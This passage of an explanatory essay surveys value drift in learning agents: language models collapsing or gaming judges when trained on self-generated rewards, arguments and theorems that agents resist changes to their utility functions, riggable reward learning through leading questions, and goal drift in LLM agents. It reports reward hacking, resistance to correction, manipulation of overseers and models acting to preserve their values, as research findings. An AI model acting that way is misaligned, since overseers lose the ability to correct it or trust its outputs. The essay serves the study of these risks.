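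One experiment showed the effect by training a model on each of 25 problems separately, using a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. But the tendency to commit to a preferred answer can carry over to other problems. Training on six problems where the model mostly rewarded wrong answers led it to solve two unseen problems that it had previously got wrong, presumably because its preferences on those two were better founded.

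Over longer runs, the gains can disappear. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority-vote answers to about 17,400 difficult problems. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at roughly double its level before training, then collapsed while its reward rose sharply. By the end, it was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This behaviour earns the highest possible reward, because attempts that all give the same answer always agree with the majority.

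He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards on another small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Performance rose and then fell with all five, but in different ways. One method multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so it favoured short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.35 for a ten-token answer and less than 0.00003 for a hundred-token answer. Two methods based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, led the model to repeat predictable text. Majority vote and self-certainty held up longest, but even with the most stable settings He and colleagues found, training collapsed after around 1,000 steps. The good results for self-certainty in Zhao and colleagues' experiment may therefore depend on how long they trained the model.

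When the collapse comes depends largely on the model. Under majority voting, fewer than 1% of the rewards for one small Qwen model were correct by about step 200. For a version that had already learned from another model's worked solutions, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also tended to gain more from training on correct answers.

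Training on small sets of problems is safer. He and colleagues ran 600 training steps on sets of different sizes and found that training stayed stable on sets of up to 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues, who trained a model on the 30 AIME problems, suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each problem, so every attempt earns the average reward and the algorithm stops changing the model. With thousands of new problems, the algorithm keeps pushing the model towards agreement. Stability on a small set therefore doesn't mean the model has found the correct answers. In one experiment with 32 problems, almost all the majority answers were wrong and remained so, although the model still improved on other tests.

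### Frozen judges and outside checks

Since the reward changes along with the model, an obvious remedy is to freeze the reward. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the winning answers, and trained on those. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as with fresh votes. But freezing failed when Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to measure confidence. After about 100 steps, the model being trained learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers. This text was very predictable to the frozen copy, so it scored highly. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the judge changed along with the model.

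The two results are compatible because Shafayat and colleagues froze a list of answers, while Zhao and colleagues froze a procedure that scores any text. With a frozen list, a model can earn its reward only by giving the stored answer, which may be wrong but can't get worse during training. With the frozen procedure, the model could search for text that scored well for bad reasons.

The second failure is an example of over-optimisation, in which an agent's score from an imperfect judge keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Suppose a judge gives good answers 7 and poor answers 3, but mistakenly gives padded answers 9. If one answer in a thousand is padded, nearly all high-scoring answers are good, and training on them helps. But padded answers score highest, so training makes them more common, until a high score mostly identifies padding. The scores become misleading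 because training has changed the mix of answers, even though the judge is the same.

The forum post *value dynamics* describes small models trained over short loops on answers that a judge selects. How strongly the judge's choices favoured a trait, such as a preference for risk, depended on the available answers, which changed as the models trained. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this increased the trait in some models and reduced it in others.

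Shafayat and colleagues found two other ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One was to stop training at the right moment, which they could identify by holding back 1% of the problems and testing the model on them with an answer key. The other was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could select without an answer key by choosing those on which the original model's votes agreed most. This lets training run longer but excludes many of the problems the model could learn most from.

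Other researchers have tried to make the vote more reliable. Majority voting ignores how the losing votes were distributed, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the most frequent answer isn't always correct, especially on complex problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Majority Voting* (2026) proposes tracking, for each problem during training, the leading answer's share of the votes and how often the leading answer changes. These measures can show that the model's answers are becoming unanimous, but not whether the answer they agree on is correct. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to the model producing its own reward from a single view of the data. It adds a second view and separates the reward from the current version of the model, and reports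 that this makes training stable.

A more direct remedy is to bring in evidence that the model doesn't control. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, so that a wrong answer can lose the vote even when the model gives it most often. He et al. recommend tasks whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. A mathematical proof checker is no less reliable when the model writes more sophisticated proofs.

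In their own experiment, He and colleagues used an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 23 from 3, 5 and 8 (3 × 5 + 8). The model checked its own solutions. Around training step 200, its checks became less accurate as it began to exploit them, but they later recovered, and its real success rate kept rising. They classify this as an external reward, which is generous, since the model is still the judge. Arithmetic makes accurate checking easier but doesn't guarantee it. The untuned version of the model learned successfully with only one of two checking prompts.

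### Comparing the robot with language models

In both cases, an easily computed signal correlated with success because of how the agent initially behaved. The robot's estimate worked because it turned right to search and circled lights anticlockwise. The majority vote worked because the language model attempted to solve each problem, so its correct attempts agreed more often than its mistakes. But neither signal measured success itself, so training on it could also reward the robot for keeping any light on its left, which gave a high estimate, or the model for always giving the same answer, which won every vote.

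The frozen confidence judge is the closest parallel to the robot. In both, the evaluator stayed the same while the behaviour changed, and the evaluator's output lost its meaning. With majority votes and a confidence measure that keeps updating, the same network produces both the behaviour and the evaluations, so training changes both. The term "semantic drift" fits these cases less exactly.

The robot began to get worse almost immediately, whereas the language models improved for hundreds of steps first. This may be because the robot was already good at its task, while the language models had abilities that they weren't using reliably. The evidence is stronger for the language models. Several groups have measured them against known answers and seen them improve and then decline, although the models were small by 2026 standards. The evidence for the robot's decline comes from one simulated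 agent, and that decline took place through selection over generations.

The language-model experiments support part of Rohde and Di Paolo's conclusion, since fixed answers and independent checks make training more stable. They also show that separating the judge from the agent is not enough, because the frozen confidence judge was separate and the model still exploited it. A judge also has to respond to something that the agent can't imitate without succeeding at the task. Proof checkers and program tests come close to meeting this requirement. Checking whether an essay is persuasive or a kitchen is clean in this way is much harder.

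## What can go wrong when the reward function itself changes?

If nobody can write a reliable test for a clean kitchen, the robot's first reward function will probably contain mistakes, and someone will want to change it later. Suppose the robot earns reward for clear worktops and therefore throws away its owner's letters. The designer could rewrite the reward function to reward keeping letters. A learning process could update it from evidence, such as the owner's complaints. If the robot has access to its own program, it could also choose to change the reward function.

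Changing the reward function changes the rule that produces the value signal, whereas semantic drift leaves that rule unchanged. Both can cause value drift, which is any change over time, intended or not, in what the agent actually pursues. Value drift can be an improvement, as when the robot stops throwing letters away.

Problems arise when an agent can predict that its reward function may change and act on that prediction. Darwin VII could not do this, because it learned from each taste without planning ahead. A planning agent has to evaluate futures in which its values differ from its current ones, and its choices depend heavily on which values it uses to evaluate them.

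### Why an agent might protect its present values

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number based on how desirable it is, so it has much the same role here as a reward function.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot whose utility function someone tries to change so that it also plays checkers. Suppose the robot plays ten games of chess a day, and after the change it would play six games of chess and four of checkers. Its present utility function counts only chess, so it evaluates the change as a loss of four games a day. If it can prevent the change by giving up less than that, it will. The robot needs only a goal and the ability to predict what its future self will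 do; it doesn't have to value its utility function for its own sake.

Omohundro thinks powerful systems will tend towards having a definite utility function, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his 2008 talk, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever and never be better off. Competition removes only the inconsistencies that rivals already exploit, but a machine that can redesign itself could look for all of its own inconsistencies.

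This part of the argument is less secure than the chess example. Omohundro acknowledges that a machine would remove its inconsistencies only if doing so did not take too many resources, and many inconsistencies may do it little harm. Some of the agents in earlier sections, such as Ashby's homeostat, had no utility function to protect. The argument applies best to an agent that already plans towards a fairly definite goal.

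Omohundro also lists three exceptions. A utility function could refer to its own stored form, for instance by rewarding the agent for the time during which the stored function has the value zero. It could also take up so much memory that the agent would gain by deleting parts it never expects to use. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves threats. Suppose a rival can steal a battery worth 5 to the robot. The robot would lose another 2 by retaliating and recover nothing, so it wouldn't retaliate, and a rival that knows this has no reason to hold back. If the robot changes its utility function to value retaliation and shows the rival its new program, the rival may leave the battery alone, which is a better outcome by the robot's original values.

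### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument into theorems. At every step in its model, an agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have from the next step onwards. In a variant, the agent chooses its next policy directly. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and later steps count for less.

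They compare three ways in which an agent might evaluate its plans:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that a modified policy would choose differently.

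If u₁ is the present utility function, u₂ the next one, and g the discount factor, the hedonistic agent maximises the average of:

u₂(events up to step 1) + g × u₃(events up to step 2) + g² × u₄(events up to step 3) + …

The other two agents use u₁ in every term. They differ only in how they predict the events.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step while it plays seriously, and would earn 0.1 by its original utility function once it no longer cared which moves it made. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant amount per step adds up to ten times that amount. The table counts from the first step after the command.

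| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of the result in each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy. The agent might then care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether it is switched off. An ignorant agent sees no difference between modifying itself and not doing so, and may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

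According to the theorem about realistic agents, if the first policy is optimal, every later policy the agent adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The theorem covers all optimal policies, whereas Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified.

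Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because these agents maximise exactly the quantity the paper uses to measure performance. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do to it. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent changing the chess program so that the screen reports a win. Omohundro's chess robot has a similar weakness if its utility function refers to an internal count of games won, because the robot could increase the count without playing.

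The hedonistic agent prefers standards that are easy to meet, much like the food-seeking robot that would score higher by valuing lamps. The realistic agent avoids this by judging future outcomes only by its current values. But this also makes it resist improvements to those values, such as a designer's correction of a mistake in its first utility function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it will prefer to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, because random exploration usually lowers the utility it expects.

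Suppose the kitchen robot expects to score 10 for clear worktops under its present reward function. After an update that protects letters, it would leave some worktops covered and score 7 by its present function. A realistic robot therefore rates the update 3 points lower than keeping its present function, for the same reason that the chess agent ignores the bug.

### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey proposed a different design in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He objected that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise the reward it expects, which doesn't match human goals. His alternative, a value learner, starts with many possible utility functions and a rule for how likely each one is, given everything that has happened. It scores a possible course of events as follows:

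score = sum over all the utility functions of (probability of the function, given those events × the number it assigns to them)

The utility functions in this list never change. Only their probabilities do, according to a rule that the designer fixes in advance.

The forum post *Value learners and wireheading* explains the scoring with a drone that delivers a sandwich. Suppose the customer is equally likely to want cheese or ham, the right sandwich is worth 1, and asking subtracts 0.1. Guessing is worth 0.5, because the drone will be right half the time. To value asking correctly, the drone has to score the delivery with the probabilities it will have after the customer answers, which makes asking worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it used its present probabilities instead, either sandwich would be worth 0.5 even after the answer, so asking would be worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the drone would never ask.

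According to the post, this resembles the hedonistic agent's mistake but differs because the update is an abstract rule, not a physical part of the drone. The rule defines which actions and observations can change the utility function, so the drone can't give itself the maximum score by rewriting its memory. But its actions still influence which observations it gets. For example, a drone that earns more for cheese sandwiches could ask a leading question such as "You want cheese, don't you?"

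### Rigging the answer

A simple calculation shows when such a question pays. Suppose a household robot considers two reward functions equally likely to be the right one. A rewards a spotless house, and B rewards a cooked dinner. The best plan for A earns 10 under A and 0 under B. The best plan for B earns 4 under B. If the robot asks an honest question and acts on the answer, its expected reward is:

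0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

Now suppose that a leading question always makes the owner answer A. The robot updates to A with certainty, cleans the house and credits itself with 10. The question hasn't changed what the owner needs, so the true expected worth of the plan is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. By its own accounting, the robot would give up as many as 3 points to be able to ask the leading question. Giving up all 3 would reduce the true expected worth to 2.

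In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the agent's whole history. The expected reward function is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. A process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change this average. In the household example, the average is half A and half B if the robot asks honestly, but entirely A if it asks the leading question.

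A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on a fact about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. Formally, there must be a way to assign probabilities to the reward functions in each possible environment so that the agent's conclusion after any history is the average of these probabilities over the environments it still considers possible. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold. The paper's counterexample is a child who asks one parent for career advice and accepts the answer as final, where becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1.

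| What the parents would answer | Type of learning process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The same, either both "banker" or both "doctor" | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| "Banker" or "doctor", with all four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, but the choice of parent matters when they disagree |
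| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the child knows this | Riggable | The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask |

The second row needs a short proof. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the child certain that banking is right, so banking must be right in that world. By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father instead, medicine must be right in that same world, and no fact about the world can match both conclusions.

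Being unriggable is therefore a fairly weak protection. In another example, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns reward if its side loses. The probability that the reward function will reward a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But it's much easier to lose on purpose than to win, so the agent makes the swap.

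Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one. Agents with the two processes would behave the same way, so the theorem offers little reassurance about how an agent will behave. The chess agent that loses on purpose, for example, has an uninfluenceable counterpart that would also lose on purpose. A designer therefore has to make sure both that the agent can't change the fact it learns about and that the fact is the right one.

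Riggable processes can even lead an agent to accept a certain loss under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother carries an extra penalty of 1. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available to a doctor. Yet for a future banker and a future doctor alike, asking her gives 1 less reward than asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that any riggable process would produce one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

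They then trained simple agents in a small grid. Money lay one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. The father stood one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The standard agent accepted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, and if it asked nobody, it gave each reward function a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent treated as correct the reward function it would have learned by walking straight to the mother, whether or not it went there. The paper calculates the true reward from the mother's answer.

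| What the parents would answer | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother and asks her, even though it can already predict her answer, because only the conversation can make its reward function certain. In the second row, it avoids both parents. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, so it takes the money and calculates its reward as 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer, and his answer differs from the mother's half the time.

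The agents learned these policies by ordinary trial and error, so nobody had to program the evasion. But the experiment mainly illustrates the theorems. Each agent had only 36 possible states, and the designers had given it accurate expectations about its parents. The experiment can't show how often a more complicated agent would discover that it can affect what it learns about its reward.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

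Language model agents can also drift from their goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal in their instructions, then exposed them to competing objectives in a simulated trading job. All the models drifted to some degree, though the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue earlier patterns as the context became longer.

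*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon et al., 2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models and found most of them robust. But many of the same models drifted when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

In these experiments, the text in the model's context changed, but its weights did not, and no reward function was updating them. This is value drift in the broad sense, because the agent came to pursue something else, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a reward function changes. This kind of drift may also be easier to reverse, because a fresh copy of the model given only the original instructions starts without the accumulated text. A new conversation would not have restored the language models that collapsed after training on their own votes, because their weights had changed.

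Some evidence also supports Omohundro's concern. Language models have sometimes acted to keep their current values when given information that further training would change those values.

### The case for values that develop

Despite these dangers, some roboticists think that a robot living among people needs values that develop. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) criticise fixed laws like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. To follow a law against harming people, a robot would have to understand the law, perceive every situation accurately and predict all the consequences of its actions.

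One proposal starts from the robot's body, whose essential variables and simulated hormones give the robot a first basis for judging what is good or bad for it. The robot then learns from people. In the main scenario, it watches one person hit another, who cries out in pain. The robot learns to anticipate the victim's reaction and uses that prediction to choose its own actions and to decide whether to intervene.

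The model describes an emotional state with four numbers. Hope and fear are expectations of good and bad events. Frustration and relief follow when those events fail to happen. The overall value of a state is:

valence = hope + relief − fear − frustration

Suppose a robot's hope of something good from taking a child's toy is 0.4, but its learned fear that the child will cry is 0.7. The valence is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, which counts against taking the toy. Balkenius and colleagues fit shame and pride into the same scheme by treating shame as expected social punishment and pride as expected social reward. The scheme leaves open whether such a robot would feel anything.

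A robot that learns its values from people's reactions can pick up information that no designer wrote down. It could learn that one family jokes by trading insults and another doesn't. Robots with different histories would develop different values, and researchers could compare them in the same scenario. However, a rule that makes cries bad doesn't necessarily make injuries bad. The robot could avoid cries by hurting people who stay quiet. Balkenius and colleagues therefore have good reason to list an understanding of causes and of other people's goals among the necessary abilities.

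Rolf and Crook, in *What if*, consider robots that create their own goals. In their design, a robot predicts which possible states would be valuable and adopts one as a goal. For example, it might predict that a cake would make its owner happy, and start baking. Some of its motivators are predefined, such as pain, curiosity and keeping itself running. Its social motivators, such as empathy and the need for acceptance, adapt through contact with people.

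They doubt that designers could write enough ethical rules for such a robot. Designers would have to anticipate every situation, some situations offer only bad options, and a longer list of rules is more likely to contain contradictions. Predefined rules might also reflect the designers' preferences more than those of the people who live with the robot.

But their own examples show how badly a new goal can turn out. A household robot that has always used whatever its owner needed may have no concept of property. If sent to fetch cash from a bank, it might steal the money. Another robot notices that a neighbour's barking dog annoys its owner, and injures or kills the dog to make the owner happy. This robot has correctly learned what its owner dislikes, but nobody has taught it what it must not do in response.

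An agent that learns its values from people can also learn their moral failings. Rolf and Crook cite Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which ordinary people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. They conclude that robots with human-like autonomy might have human-like moral flaws, and stop short of recommending building such robots.

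This warning seems fair, but the comparison with people may be too reassuring. Manufacturers could copy one robot's acquired values into thousands of others, which nobody can do with a person's. A robot that seeks acceptance could also spend its time with people who are easy to please, which would make its social learning riggable, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms.

### Safeguards

Designers could keep a small core of values fixed and let the rest develop. The kitchen robot might learn what counts as tidy but never learn to value hurting anyone. The core's wording then can't change, but the core still depends on concepts the robot learns. If the robot comes to classify a sleeping person as furniture, an unchanged rule about people no longer protects that person. And if the designer makes a mistake in the core, the robot can't correct it through learning.

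In *Variable Value Alignment by Design; averting risks with robot religion*, White hypothesizes that brain development during childhood and adolescence establishes value orientations that later experience hardly changes. A robot's values could similarly develop freely for a period, after which its designers would examine them and fix the most important ones. This would give the designers something definite to test, although a robot could behave well throughout the tests and meet its first hard case later. White's hypothesis comes from comparing Saint Augustine's account of his own life with current brain research, so it is at most a suggestion for robot designers.

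Slow updates give people time to notice a problem, and they work well against random errors. Suppose the weight a robot gives to tidiness can change by at most one percentage point a day. If each day's error is equally likely to go up or down, most of the errors cancel, and after 100 days the weight will typically have moved by about 10 points. An agent that pushes the weight the same way every day could move it by 100 points, from 0 to 100 percent. Slow updates are a much weaker defence against an agent that has a reason to push. They also delay repairs, so the kitchen robot would keep throwing letters away for longer.

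Outside correction, in which people inspect the robot and rewrite its reward function, can deal with mistakes that nobody foresaw. But a realistic agent has a reason to prevent the correction. In the kitchen example, the designer could give the robot 3 points for each update to offset its expected loss. The robot would then have no reason to resist updates, but it would also have no reason to keep the update mechanism working. If it received 4 points instead, it would have a reason to provoke updates.

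Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". People decide what to modify based on what they see and hear, and the agent influences both. Correction can still be useful, because an agent that can't predict its owner's decisions, or can't easily affect them, gains little from trying to influence them. The risk increases as the agent gets better at predicting people.

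The most precise remedy is to make the reward depend on a fact that the agent cannot influence. In the paper's example, if the designers tell an agent to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can only find out what was written. If they refer to the reward that someone will write in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. But they could also refer to the reward that someone *would have* written in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but it can't learn from that note what the person would have written.

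Armstrong and colleagues show that the same construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy, and the correct reward function is the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. The counterfactual agent in the grid worked this way. It matched or outperformed the standard agent in every test, but the comparison favours it because the paper defined the true reward by the counterfactual agent's standard.

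The choice of default policy determines whose answer counts as correct. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted. If the default had led to the father, his answer would have counted instead. A real robot would also have to estimate what people would have said in a situation that never happened, and its designers would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Training could not alter the stored majority votes that steadied the language models in the previous section, but some of those votes were still wrong.

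An unalterable fact can also become out of date. If the owner develops a nut allergy after sealing a request for walnut cake in the envelope, the request is no longer a good guide to what the owner wants. The designer could instead use what the owner would have written knowing about the allergy, but this is harder to estimate, and someone has to anticipate allergies. Armstrong and colleagues leave to further research whether a learning process could be almost unriggable but easier to specify and to modify while it runs.
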